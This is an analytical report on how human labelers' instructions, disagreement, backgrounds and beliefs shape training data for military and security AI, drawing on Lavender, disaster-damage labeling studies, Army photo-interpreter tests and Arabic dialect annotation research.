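The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies using AI to identify operatives. In an explanation that it updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) maintains that a trained analyst must identify every target and that an authorized officer must approve it. It adds that analysts have already "gathered, assessed, and categorized" the intelligence behind tools such as Lavender. So even by the military's account, people sort the material into categories before the software processes it, though the IDF doesn't name the categories in the explanation.

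RUSI points out that nobody can fully verify the reported claims without access to the systems. Cox, a former military lawyer who replied to Elliott, warns against treating anonymous sources as established fact. Elliott suggests both sides may be partly right, because the military may be describing how the process is supposed to work while the sources describe what happened in the first weeks of the war. That could explain the dispute over how carefully people reviewed targets, but it doesn't show who was in the training data.

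None of the reporting mentions a data vendor. The people who prepared the training data were working with military intelligence and knew far more about Gaza than a crowdworker would. Lavender is therefore evidence of how much a definition can affect a model, but it is not evidence against outsourcing. A contractor with the same list would presumably have produced much the same model, and might have been slower to notice the problem, since the source who objected knew the difference between a civil defense worker and a militant.

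### Legal status as a label

The law of war has its own categories. According to the IDF's statement of the rules, a person is a lawful target if he belongs to an organized armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or directly participates in hostilities. An object is a lawful target if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action. An image is sometimes enough to apply these categories. A tank, for example, is military by nature and recognizable by sight. Use and purpose are harder to judge, because a pickup carrying ammunition under a tarpaulin looks the same from above as one carrying melons.

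Direct participation in hostilities is even harder to judge. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross sets three tests: the act must be likely to cause sufficiently serious harm, the harm must follow directly from the act, and the act must be designed to support one side against the other. A civilian loses protection only while participating. Even if the drone image of the man beside the field were sharp enough to show a rifle, he could be guarding sheep or on his way to join an ambush. He could also be a civilian who fired at soldiers yesterday but has since gone home, and the law may protect him again. A longer video would help show what he is doing, but it would help much less in establishing whether he belongs to an armed group, which usually requires other intelligence.

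If a schema includes "combatant", labelers have to guess a person's legal status, and the training data store the guess in the same form as an observation. It would be safer to have labelers record what they can see, such as "long object on shoulder", and leave legal status to people with other evidence and legal training. The buyer would lose some convenience, because a model trained on visible features cannot sort people into targets and non-targets.

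Human Rights Watch notes that the label "terrorist" is not a defined term in the law of war, and Israeli authorities have applied it broadly, including to Palestinian human rights organizations in the West Bank. If the people who assembled Lavender's training data used similarly broad definitions, its scores would reflect them. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found Lavender in violation of international humanitarian law.

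The law also presumes that people are civilians. The equivalent labeling instruction would be "when in doubt, mark as civilian". Lavender's reported method does not allow for such a rule, since it scores everyone in the population on their resemblance to a militant. A buyer that wrote "when in doubt, mark armed" would nearly reverse the presumption, even if it considered the rule a technical setting.

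### What labelers take from examples and clients

Labelers also learn from the examples in their instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 collections of test questions for language software. Crowdworkers had written the questions after reading a few samples. On average, 73% of a collection's samples shared one pattern of words, and about 61% of the workers' questions repeated it. In one collection, about how long events last, every sample contained "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions. For two of the collections, the researchers compared questions that people wrote with and without samples. The pattern was much rarer without samples, which is good evidence that the samples caused it.

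The pattern affected the models too. A smaller language model trained only on questions with the pattern scored 56 on similar questions and 42 on the rest. Training on all the questions raised the lower score to 52, and a larger model was less sensitive. These workers were writing sentences, though, and someone drawing boxes on a drone image has less opportunity to copy. The risk with images is that labelers learn from the samples what to look for. If every sample of "armed" shows a rifle held across the chest, they may miss a rifle slung on a man's back and mistake a spade he is holding in front of him for a weapon. A buyer that revises its instructions midway, as Google's engineers did for Maven, could change these habits partway through the data.

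Labelers seldom seem to object to poor categories. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at labeling companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia and conducted 24 interviews with labelers, managers and engineers. Nearly all the workers in Sofia were refugees from the Middle East. One client had them sort faces into seven ethnic groups, with separate categories for Chinese, Japanese and Korean people but none for people from the Middle East. The labeler who managed the project said that nobody had asked him a question about it. When a label was in doubt, the company asked the client, and its founder said, "we usually obey everything that they say".

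In Buenos Aires, a client told a reviewer that labels she had been sure of were wrong, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along. Her team later got a rare chance to design its own categories, for vehicles entering a gas station. They worried about what the client expected, and their quality analyst said they tried to guess what it would value most. When Miceli and colleagues asked what quality meant, people at both companies, and managers at others, gave roughly the same answer, that it meant doing what the client expects.

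The evidence comes from a few civilian companies that hire people from poor or vulnerable groups, who may be especially reluctant to argue. The workers Miceli and colleagues met assumed that a client who had collected its own images knew best how to read them. Defense vendors probably defer to their clients too, because an intelligence agency supplies the images and knows what it wants them for, though a veteran on a cleared vendor's staff might be readier to say that a category makes no sense. Deference is often right, since a labeler should accept a correction from an agency that knows which bomber is on the runway. It does more damage with a category like "suspicious behavior", where the client may have no better view of the facts than the labeler.

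### Whether written rules make judgments accountable

Röttger and colleagues argue that strict instructions have an advantage. A written rule shows which view the labels are supposed to follow, so people can examine it and object. If the instructions require a visible barrel before anyone is marked "armed", a military lawyer can ask about rifles wrapped in cloth. The lawyer could not ask that of 200 labelers who had each gone by instinct. The accounts of Lavender do not mention a written definition of "Hamas operative". If one had existed and had listed civil defense workers, a lawyer could have removed them before training began.

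This argument depends on who can read the rules. Röttger and colleagues cite Facebook's 300-page guidelines for moderators, which were not public until a whistleblower leaked them. NGA's request for Sequoia is classified, so officials with clearances may be able to challenge any labeling rules it contains, but the people in the images cannot.

Even a public rulebook may not explain a particular label, because labelers usually don't record which guideline they applied, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out. Suppose a model mistakes hoes for rifles, and an investigator finds a thousand frames of farmers marked "armed". The labelers may have followed a bad rule, misread a good one or ignored both. A bad rule calls for new instructions, and the other errors call for retraining the labelers or checking their work more closely, but the stored labels look the same in every case. The paper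 proposes storing the guidelines a labeler used with each label, and identifies only one earlier project, on antisemitism, that required this. Recording the guidelines would slow the labeling down.

Miceli and colleagues add that it is hard to trace responsibility among labelers, reviewers, managers and clients, because hardly anyone documents who decided what. They want clients to keep their instructions and a record of how they resolved ambiguous cases. For xView, that record would include the makers' answer about facilities and buildings. Such records would make it much easier to see which judgments were the client's.

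## How often labelers disagree about images from above

Labelers who follow the same written rules often label the same image differently. The largest recent measurements come from civilian work on buildings damaged in disasters. The nearest thing to public figures on how much military image analysts agree comes from the US Army's tests of its own photo interpreters in the 1960s.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

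The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two labelers give the same label. When one category is rare, this share can be high even if the labelers often disagree about which items belong in it. Suppose two people sort 1,000 vehicles into "military" and "civilian". Each marks 50 as military, but only 25 vehicles are on both lists. They disagree about 50 vehicles and agree about the other 950, so their agreement is 95%. Yet when one of them marks a vehicle as military, the other does so only half the time.

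Kappa corrects for this by estimating how often they would agree if each still marked 5% of the vehicles as military but picked them at random. Both would choose "military" for 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of the vehicles and "civilian" for 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. Agreement by chance is therefore 90.5%. Kappa divides the labelers' gain over chance by the largest gain they could have made:

κ = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47

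A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each labeler had marked half the vehicles as military and they had still agreed on 95% of them, chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.90. A vendor that advertises 95% agreement therefore tells the buyer little unless it also reports how common each category was.

Kappa cannot detect a mistake that both labelers make, and it requires a fixed list of items. Someone who searches a photograph for vehicles chooses which objects to mark as well as how to label them, and there is no natural way to count the places where two searchers both saw nothing. Studies of searching usually report accuracy and completeness instead. Accuracy here means the share of a person's marks that are right, and completeness is the share of the real objects that the person found.

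### The same buildings from a drone and from a satellite

*Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compares labels for 15,814 buildings in the paths of Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. Each building had a label based on drone images, in which a pixel covers a few centimeters, and at least one based on satellite images, in which a pixel covers 30 centimeters or more. The people who labeled and reviewed the satellite images did not see the drone images or their labels. Both sets used the Joint Damage Scale, which runs from "no damage" through "minor damage" and "major damage" to "destroyed".

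The drone and satellite labels differed for 29% of the buildings, the lowest of four estimates. Many buildings appeared in several satellite images, and the researchers got 29% by choosing a satellite label that matched the drone label whenever there was one. The figure was 32% when they used the satellite image taken closest in time to the drone flight, and 36% when they chose a mismatch whenever possible. The 32% is probably the best guide to practice, because a relief agency could not choose images by how well they matched labels it did not have.

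Satellite labels generally showed less damage than drone labels. Buildings with "minor damage" in the drone labels were more likely to have "no damage" than "minor damage" in the satellite labels. Among buildings with "major damage" in the drone labels, more than twice as many had a lower satellite label as had a matching one. Only the number of "destroyed" buildings was about the same in both sets. The disagreement is therefore systematic, so adding labelers would not remove it.

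Two satellite images of the same building received different labels only 7.4% of the time. Manzini and colleagues conclude that ordinary variation among satellite labels cannot explain the gap between satellite and drone labels. The 7.4% may be too low, because their review committee looked at all the satellite images of a building together, which would tend to make the labels alike. Even so, ordinary variation would not explain why the satellite labels lean toward less damage.

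Drone labels can be wrong even though the images are sharper. Floodwater can ruin a house without marking the roof, so both labels may be "no damage" for a house that nobody can live in. Drone labels can also overstate the damage. After Hurricane Laura, agencies relied on drone images instead of inspecting houses in Lake Charles, Louisiana. According to a National Academies study that Manzini and colleagues cite, people mislabeled the damage, and repairable houses were demolished as a result. The researchers' comparison shows that at least one set of labels misrepresents the damage, but they had no labels from inspectors at the buildings to determine which.

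### What a reviewer leaves uncorrected

*Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) followed 74,128 building labels through two rounds of review. Of the 187 labelers, 179 were school students who volunteered through outreach events. They received about seven minutes of instruction, then labeled for 45 minutes with organizers there to correct misunderstandings. The median time per building outline was two seconds or less. One reviewer then checked each image, and a committee made the final decision.

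| Image source | Width of a pixel | Initial labels the committee changed | Labels the committee changed after one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | about 3 cm | unknown | 6.85% |
| Crewed aircraft | about 15 cm | 25.27% | 14.05% |
| Satellite | about 30 cm | 36.95% | 20.86% |

The first drone figure is missing because the labeling software did not keep the original drone labels. The 2025 and 2026 studies seem to share much of their data, so they should not count as two independent findings.

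Judged by the committee's decisions, the single reviewers erred mainly by changing too few labels. When a reviewer changed a satellite label, the committee kept the new label 77% of the time, but it also changed 20% of the satellite labels that reviewers had left alone. Reviewers may need a strong reason to replace a label that already seems plausible, especially when they have thousands more to check.

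These percentages measure how often labels changed within one project, not how often they were wrong, because the committee had never visited the buildings either. Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the students' judgment. The software had split many buildings across neighboring images, and when the pieces received different labels, the project kept the most severe one. The committee presumably reversed some of the resulting exaggeration. The students and the mix of storms also varied by image source, so Manzini and colleagues cannot say how much of the pattern is due to resolution.

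The figure is much lower for xBD, the collection of satellite images for which the Joint Damage Scale was written. The Defense Department funded the work. The preliminary report, *Creating xBD* (Gupta, Goodman and colleagues, 2019), describes two rounds of checks by labelers, after which experts would sample 4% of the labeling tasks. If they found one wrong task, the whole batch would go back for relabeling. According to the final report, *xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019), experts from the California Air National Guard, NASA and the disaster agency FEMA found that about 2–3% of labels were wrong and corrected them themselves. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) calls the labels comparatively high in quality for a collection of this size.

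Reviewers thus corrected 2–3% of the labels in one project and 21% in the other, although both projects used the same scale and the same kind of image, and both sets of labels had already been reviewed. The xBD labelers may have been better, but the checks also differed. An expert who samples finished labels is likely to ask whether each one is acceptable and may let a borderline label pass, while a committee that goes through every building is more likely to ask which label fits best. The mix of buildings matters too. About 74% of the damage labels in xBD are "no damage", so a labeler could match that share of the collection by giving every building that label without looking.

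Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024), in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, compared voting with review. They had 24 Israeli students mark solar panels in aerial photographs of Bedouin settlements in the Negev desert. In half the groups, which used voting, three students worked independently, and a panel counted if at least two had marked it. In the other groups, which used review, one student marked the panels and two others corrected the result in turn. Voting lowered the share of false marks by 3 percentage points for finding panels and 12 points for outlining them. It did not reduce the number of missed panels, and overall scores did not differ significantly.

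The experiment shows only that voting had a modest advantage over review by fellow students working one after another, though Manzini and colleagues cite it as evidence that voting outperforms independent expert review. Six of the students had professional labeling experience, averaging 22 months, and did no better than the rest. Six people are too few to settle whether experience helps, and solar panels are much easier to learn to recognize than camouflaged missile launchers.

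### Army photo interpreters

The Army's figures come mostly from beginners who had just finished its photo interpretation course or were about to. In *Human Factors Studies in Image Interpretation*, a set of papers introduced by Martinek and Sadacca (1961), John Ranes reports giving 109 graduates photographs of a North Korean convoy from early in the Korean War. They had 30 minutes to find the vehicles and name them in broad terms such as "truck" or "tank". The photographs showed 14 identifiable vehicles, and the graduates averaged 8.4 right identifications and 8.3 wrong ones, an accuracy of 50%. In the second 15 minutes, they added an average of 0.9 right answers and 1.7 wrong ones. Those who received a view from another angle halfway through added more wrong answers than those who kept the same photographs.

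To score such tests, experienced interpreters first labeled the photographs, using historical records where they could, and two other groups of specialists checked their answers. The few objects they could not agree on were not scored. The small number of disputes suggests that experienced analysts mostly agree about good photographs, but the specialists were checking existing answers, which probably made them agree more than they would have independently. Leaving out the disputed objects also removed the cases that would have shown most about disagreement among professionals.

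*Commissions V, VI and VII (Part 6)* describes a class of 17 enlisted men who searched another, harder set of Korean War photographs. On average, they correctly located 19 of 65 targets and made 43 wrong identifications, most of them natural formations mistaken for military targets. Each man made between 22 and 91 wrong identifications, but different men seldom made the same mistake. For three of the better interpreters, keeping only the answers that at least two had given independently raised accuracy to 85% and slightly improved completeness. Most of these false alarms were therefore noise that comparing labelers' answers can remove.

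Doten, Cockrell and Sadacca (1966), in *The Use of Teams in Image Interpretation*, had trainees check one another's work in pairs, using photographs of Army maneuvers. Counting only the targets that both men reported gave an accuracy of 92% and a completeness of 57%. Letting the checker make the final decision lowered accuracy to 84% but raised completeness to 65%. When the men discussed their disagreements and kept only the targets they then agreed on, accuracy was 88% and completeness was 65%. Counting only the targets that both men reported could therefore lose 8% of the real targets because one man had missed them or called them something else.

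Checking left many errors in place, as it did in the hurricane project. In a second experiment, checkers who went through all of their partners' answers corrected or removed 40 of 78 wrong identifications. They also looked for targets their partners had missed, adding 58 right identifications and 35 wrong ones. A partner's confidence in an identification was not a reliable guide to whether it needed checking, as the correlation between his confidence and its being correct was 0.41. His confidence that he had found everything in a photograph was nearly useless, with a correlation of 0.12.

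Misses were harder to reduce than false alarms. Cockrell (1969), in *Maintaining Target Detection Proficiency Through Team Consensus Feedback*, had 48 new interpreters practice in teams for three days, comparing their answers without learning the right ones. Another 12 practiced alone. The teams improved more than those 12 at not reporting targets that weren't there, but not at finding real ones. Voting produced the same pattern in the solar panel study. Comparing answers exposes a tank that only one person imagined, but labels that several people agree on can still omit the best-hidden targets because none of them noticed those.

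According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Disagreements help team perception, study finds* (2020), disagreement within a team may help soldiers identify armored vehicles. But there appears to be no public kappa for experienced analysts labeling the same military images, for either Maven or Sequoia.

### Why labelers disagree

Resolution probably explains much of the difference between drone and satellite labels, since the buildings and the damage scale were the same. A few missing roof tiles may be obvious in a drone image but invisible in a satellite image, whatever instructions labelers receive. But the images also differed in angle and date, and the two sets of labels came from separate labeling efforts. A buyer can pay for sharper images or ask for less detailed labels. Manzini and colleagues suggest that for some images it may be better to record only that a building is present.

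Vague categories cause disagreement even when the image is sharp. In Gupta and colleagues' published version of the Joint Damage Scale, "water surrounding structure" is minor damage but a building "surrounded by water/mud" has major damage, so two careful labelers could choose different levels for the same flooded house. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) points out that in floods the scale makes a building's surroundings part of its label. A model trained on such labels may learn to detect water near a house instead of damage to it. Gupta and colleagues kept the descriptions general so that one scale would cover fires, floods and earthquakes, and accepted that this would cause some noise in the labels.

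The evidence on training is mixed. The students who labeled hurricane damage had less than an hour of guidance, but there was no better-trained group to compare them with, so we don't know how many of their labels more training would have changed. In the Army tests on Korean War photographs, ten officers made about half as many wrong identifications as the enlisted men, although both groups had taken a photo interpretation course. Doten and colleagues found no significant difference between pairs with high course grades and aptitude scores and pairs with low ones, but their teams generally improved with practice.

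Labelers also differ in how sure they want to be before they mark something. Those in the solar panel study were cautious, missing more panels than they marked by mistake, and they were highly confident about 84% of the objects they marked. The enlisted men with the Korean War photographs, by contrast, reported more than twice as many false targets as real ones. Army tests of this kind came with maps and information about enemy forces, which may have led the men to expect targets and guess more readily. If a buyer does not specify how sure labelers should be, one labeler may mark four times as many false targets as another, as happened in that class.

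### Battle damage and military vehicles

From above, a collapsed building is easy to recognize whether a storm or a bomb destroyed it, while partial damage is harder to see. If satellite labels of bombed towns understate damage as the hurricane labels did, a model trained on them will report too little damage. An army might then strike a building it had already disabled, and it would underestimate the damage to civilian homes. A bomb can pass through a roof and wreck the floors below while leaving only a small hole, so the error could be larger than with hurricanes, though the hurricane studies cannot show by how much.

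Armies also ask different questions about damage. Gupta and colleagues note that inspectors on the ground assess whether a building still functions, and that its appearance from a satellite is only a substitute for this. A commander wants to know whether a bridge can carry tanks or a radar station can still transmit, and the Joint Damage Scale has no category for either. Gupta and colleagues also found that the scale analysts at the California Air National Guard used depended on the type of disaster, the agency asking and the purpose of the assessment. Two equally good analysts could therefore label the same building differently if they were working for different customers.

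The old Army studies are closer to military vehicle labeling than the hurricane studies are, but their error rates are a poor guide to present-day work because the interpreters were beginners working against the clock with photographs on film. A cleared labeler in Virginia can zoom in and, with drone video, watch a vehicle move. The difference between false alarms and misses is more likely to carry over, because it appeared both with Army vehicles in the 1960s and with solar panels in 2024. Both kinds of error should be rare for a large bomber on a runway. Anyone can easily miss a truck under trees. Labelers can clearly see a pickup that might belong to a militia and still have no way of telling whose it is. A single agreement figure for all three would mostly reflect whichever was most common in the collection.

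## How labelers' backgrounds and beliefs affect labels for text and speech

Security agencies also pay for labelers to transcribe and translate recorded speech, and to sort messages by whether they are threatening, extremist or false. A labeler can read every word of a message and still not know what the writer meant. Nearly all the public experiments on language labeling are civilian, and most concern offensive social media posts.

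### What the labeler adds to the words

Suppose an intercepted Arabic message reads "the shabab are coming tonight". *Shabab* is an everyday word for "young men" or "the guys", but it is also the name of the Somali armed group Al-Shabaab. The labeler has to supply the missing context. Someone whose cousins write like this before a football match will probably mark the message "no threat". Someone who has spent two years reading militants' messages, or who already distrusts the people who live where the message came from, may mark it "threat". The stored label doesn't record the labeler's reasoning. A classifier trained on many such labels will flag messages with this word as threats about as often as its labelers did.

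A buyer can test whether a labeler knows that the Arabic word *shabab* can mean friends. Political belief is harder to test for, because it affects whether a labeler judges a message to be angry or threatening, and there is no answer key for that judgment.

### Transcribing unfamiliar speech

Transcribers' beliefs have little effect on a transcript, but they still guess at unclear words. Ismail, who transcribed Somali for Appen from a refugee camp in Kenya, told reporters that the voices were sometimes muffled and that he might play a sentence three or four times, according to the Pulitzer Center. The clips also came in no order, so one might be of someone in a market and the next of someone saying that security in the city was poor. Without the rest of the conversation, he had to work out unclear words from what a Somali speaker would be likely to say. A speaker of a different Somali dialect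 might have expected a different word.

Even a word that a transcriber heard clearly could have several spellings. Will, the manager whose team had only an Italian dictionary to help standardize spelling, recalled that Somalis had written in Arabic script until the 1970s and that years of war had followed. If transcribers spell a town's name three ways equally often, an analyst who searches for one spelling will find about a third of the conversations that mention the town. A standard spelling solves this, but it may follow one dialect's pronunciation more closely than another's, and speech software trained on it could work better for some speakers than others.

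No public test appears to have measured how accurate such Somali transcripts are. The nearest experiment is a US study, *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019), which tested certified court reporters on African American English. To be certified, reporters must reach 95% or 98% accuracy, but the exams do not cover nonstandard dialects. The reporters tested reached 82.9%, and in 31% of 2,241 transcriptions their errors changed the content, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Study shows court reporters transcribe testimony by African Americans incorrectly* (2019).

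The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that one court reporter transcribed "That cop partner been got transferred" as "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred." In the original sentence, the stressed "been" means that the transfer happened a good while ago. Black court reporters, about a quarter of the sample, were better at paraphrasing what they heard and made fewer syntax errors. The court reporters were professionals working in their own country and language, so a vendor's general accuracy rate is weak evidence of how well its staff transcribe any particular dialect.

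### Sorting messages in Arabic dialects

Arabic speakers share a standard language that they learn at school, but their everyday dialects differ so much that they can't always understand one another. Dataset makers often ignore this and assign texts at random to native speakers of any dialect. Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024), in *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, used software to score how far each text in 15 datasets departed from standard Arabic. In three of the datasets, labelers identified the dialect itself. In the other 12, they answered questions such as whether a text was offensive or sarcastic, and in 8 of those they agreed less often on texts that were further from standard Arabic.

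This is a correlation, and Keleg and colleagues did not know which dialects the labelers spoke. They cite two experiments that compared how people labeled their own dialect and other dialects. Labelers judged sarcasm more accurately in their own dialect and were more lenient about hate speech in it. The leniency could mean that they recognized harsh jokes as jokes, or that they excused people like themselves.

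Agreement fell most consistently for harmless texts. Keleg and colleagues suggest that a single insult, such as "you insect", is enough for a labeler to mark a comment as offensive, but a labeler must understand the whole comment to be sure it is harmless. If threat labels work the same way, labelers who half understand a dialect will tend to agree, possibly wrongly, that a message with an alarming word is a threat.

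Something similar may have happened at Meta, which owns Facebook. In 2022, the consultancy BSR published a review of the company's moderation decisions during the May 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza. It found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic posts than Hebrew ones, relative to the number of speakers. BSR judged that Meta's classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, partly because they had learned from reviewers who lacked the necessary knowledge of the language and culture. It did not measure how much this contributed to the wrongful removals, which also had other causes. For example, Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and its rules drew on American lists of terrorist organizations.

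BSR also describes a wrong terrorism label applied by a contractor's employee. While copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, the employee added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags, a mistake that almost any Palestinian reviewer would have noticed. This hid the hashtag from search results during the crisis, when many people were using it to write about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

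In November 2024 Meta began sending Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect. Meta (2025) expects fewer errors as a result, but its final update on the BSR review gives no figures from before and after the change.

### Political belief and offensive posts

In the best-known experiment on belief, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were, then answered questions about their own attitudes. On posts hostile to Black people, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs gave lower offensiveness ratings. The correlation was −0.51, so the scale accounts for about a quarter of the variation between raters. The correlation with conservative politics was −0.37. Race made less difference, with Black raters averaging 3.85 out of 5 and white raters 3.59.

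In a second study, which was closer to ordinary labeling work, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings for each post. Raters with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but political leaning no longer had a clear effect on those ratings. Conservatives did, however, rate posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. Sap and colleagues had expected white raters to find this dialect more offensive than Black raters did, but in the first study the two groups did not differ significantly.

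They also compared these ratings with the scores of Perspective, a widely used commercial system for detecting toxic language. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 with the ratings of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it is only weak evidence that the system's scores reflect one group's view more than the other's. These results also don't show how the same people would label threats, since a labeler who finds an insult acceptable may still take a bomb threat seriously.

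### Who labels extremist content

People who build datasets of extremist material often publish little about the labelers, and sometimes don't have the information themselves. In *Beyond Dataset Creation*, Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2024) worked on an EU-funded collection of far-right, jihadist and other radical posts in English, French and Arabic. A contractor had gathered the posts and graded each on a five-level scale by how strongly it called for action. The researchers lacked detailed information about how the contractor had done this, so they recruited two linguists to relabel the French posts and many of the English ones. Both linguists were women with master's degrees who spoke French natively. One was aged 25 to 30 and the other 40 to 45.

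For calls to action, the linguists' kappa was 0.43 in French and 0.13 in English. They were fluent in English, but extremist posts are full of wordplay such as "Klan Chowder", which someone who grew up elsewhere may miss. They also found the English posts much cruder and more violent than the French ones, which could have made the scale harder to apply. Their kappa was 0.40 on a sample of English posts written by a language model, which suggests that the real posts' language and tone caused more of the difficulty than the linguists' command of English.

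Riabi and colleagues trained a classifier on the contractor's French labels and scored it with F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses. The classifier scored 66 out of 100 against the contractor's labels, but 53 against the majority of all three labels, including the contractor's. A buyer who tested it only on the contractor's labels would not see the lower score. Background does not explain the whole gap, because the contractor followed strict guidelines while the linguists were encouraged to use their own judgment.

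Other security datasets depend on very few labelers. For *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (2025), one woman and two men from the same team sorted 839 quotations into "centrist", "extremist" and "terrorist". They worked independently and did not see the speakers' names. But the definition of "terrorist" included a willingness to kill or harm civilians, which they had to infer from the quotations. They labeled only 28 quotations "terrorist". If another team had moved seven of those to "extremist", software would have had a quarter fewer examples of terrorist speech to learn from.

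Specialists also disagree about labels. Three experts independently labeled 102 items for *Manufactured Divisiveness* (2026), a study of seven influence operations on social media. Many of the items were chosen because they lay on the border between divisive and hateful. The experts marked 30, 34 and 42 of them as hateful, and pairwise kappa ranged from 0.37 to 0.50. They would presumably agree more on ordinary posts.

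*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) shows that agreement between an expert and crowdworkers depends heavily on the difficulty of the item. An expert relabeled 120 items from a collection of TikTok content about immigrants without seeing the crowdworkers' labels. The expert gave the same label on 96% of the items where the crowdworkers had been unanimous, but matched the majority on only 72% of the items where they had split. An agency could save money by using ordinary labelers for the clear cases, but on the unclear ones a single expert only adds one more opinion.

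### Why groups are a poor guide to individuals

The strongest evidence that a buyer can't correct for these effects by hiring the right mix of ages, sexes and races comes from *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025). The paper combined five American datasets, totaling 147,297 labels from 2,614 people, that covered offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of conversations with chatbots. The safety ratings came from DICES, a dataset published in 2024 with about 100 ratings for each of 350 conversations, compared with about three per item in many datasets.

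Orlikowski and colleagues trained a language model to predict the label a particular person would give a text. When the training data included other labels by that person, adding the person's age, gender, race and education improved the predictions a little. Adding an identification number improved them much more, because the model could then learn the person's habits. The small gain from the four traits came mainly from people with a unique combination of them. If only one labeler is a Black man in his sixties with a doctorate, that description identifies him as well as a number would. For people who were not in the training data, the traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

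*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023), which reports an earlier experiment on toxic posts, also found no significant benefit from such traits. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that an individual behaves like the average member of a group. Group averages can differ without helping much to predict an individual's ratings. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, Black raters found anti-Black posts more offensive on average than white raters did. But if the ratings followed a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen Black rater would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen white rater only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if race made no difference.

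*Beyond Demographics* covers only Americans and only four traits, leaving out politics, attitudes and dialect. It also cites another study in which demographic traits did improve predictions. Its results are compatible with the finding that beliefs affect labels, since people of the same age, race and education can believe very different things.

The newest Arabic study shows that closely matched labelers can still differ widely. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three citizens of each country, all born and still living there, labeled every comment in their dialect as sexist or not. Overall, the three labelers disagreed on 34% of the comments. One Moroccan marked 33% of the Moroccan comments as sexist and another marked 55%, while the three Egyptians each marked between 32% and 36% of the Egyptian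 comments.

Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. All nine labelers got at least 95% of the hidden check questions right, and when they saw a comment again in a later session, they gave the same answer 93% of the time. The check questions had clear answers, so they did not test how strictly each person judged ambiguous comments. Three people are too few to represent a country, and each group labeled different comments, so the study does not show whether Moroccans are generally stricter than Egyptians.

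Some of the hard cases in labeling sexism resemble those in labeling extremism. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 comments that the language model GPT-5.6 Terra had labeled sexist but that the majority of labelers, and two smaller models trained on their labels, had not. The largest group was 35 comments that gave religious advice or told women to dress modestly. All three labelers had marked 23 of these "not sexist". A security labeler who knows little about Islam could similarly mistake a pious phrase for a sign of radicalism.

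### Recruiting by identity

Hiring native speakers makes sense when the task depends on understanding the language. Buyers should test labelers on the dialect itself, using idioms and recordings from the area, because citizenship does not guarantee that someone knows it. Bazaid and Zubiaga first recruited people by country of residence alone, and added the rules on citizenship and birthplace after some labelers' answers differed sharply from everyone else's. The rules probably selected labelers who knew the dialect better, but they may also have made each community look more united than it is.

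Speakers of some dialects are scarce, particularly where there is a war. For Arabic, Keleg and colleagues suggest assigning these speakers the most strongly dialectal texts and letting any Arabic speaker label the rest. Security clearance rules make the shortage worse for American agencies.

Hiring by nationality achieves much less when the label is a matter of opinion. A vendor that adds one Somali to a team adds only one person's view, and a second Somali might disagree with the first about half the borderline messages. According to *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that communities have reclaimed, simply comparing members of a group with outsiders misses the range of views inside the group. A buyer would learn more by having every candidate label the same hundred borderline messages and comparing how often each person chooses "threat".

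Choosing labelers by their beliefs would probably change the labels more than choosing them by race, but the buyer would then, in effect, be choosing the labels. Sap and colleagues note that some makers of hate speech datasets selected crowdworkers for their liberal views. An agency could just as easily select people who share its view of what counts as a threat.

### What a wrong label does in each task

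An error in a transcript changes the record. If a transcriber writes "Ben" instead of "been", an analyst may look for a man who does not exist. If transcribers make the same error often enough, speech software trained on their work will repeat it when transcribing recordings that no person checks.

A translation error can mislead careful labelers. In Levantine Arabic, parents say "may you bury me" to their children as an endearment, meaning they hope to die first. Suppose a translator from another region renders it literally, and labelers who read only the English mark the message as a threat. Five labelers would probably agree because they all see the same bad translation, though one Lebanese reader with the original text could catch the mistake. If the buyer then attaches the label to the original Arabic, a classifier will learn to give affectionate parents higher threat scores.

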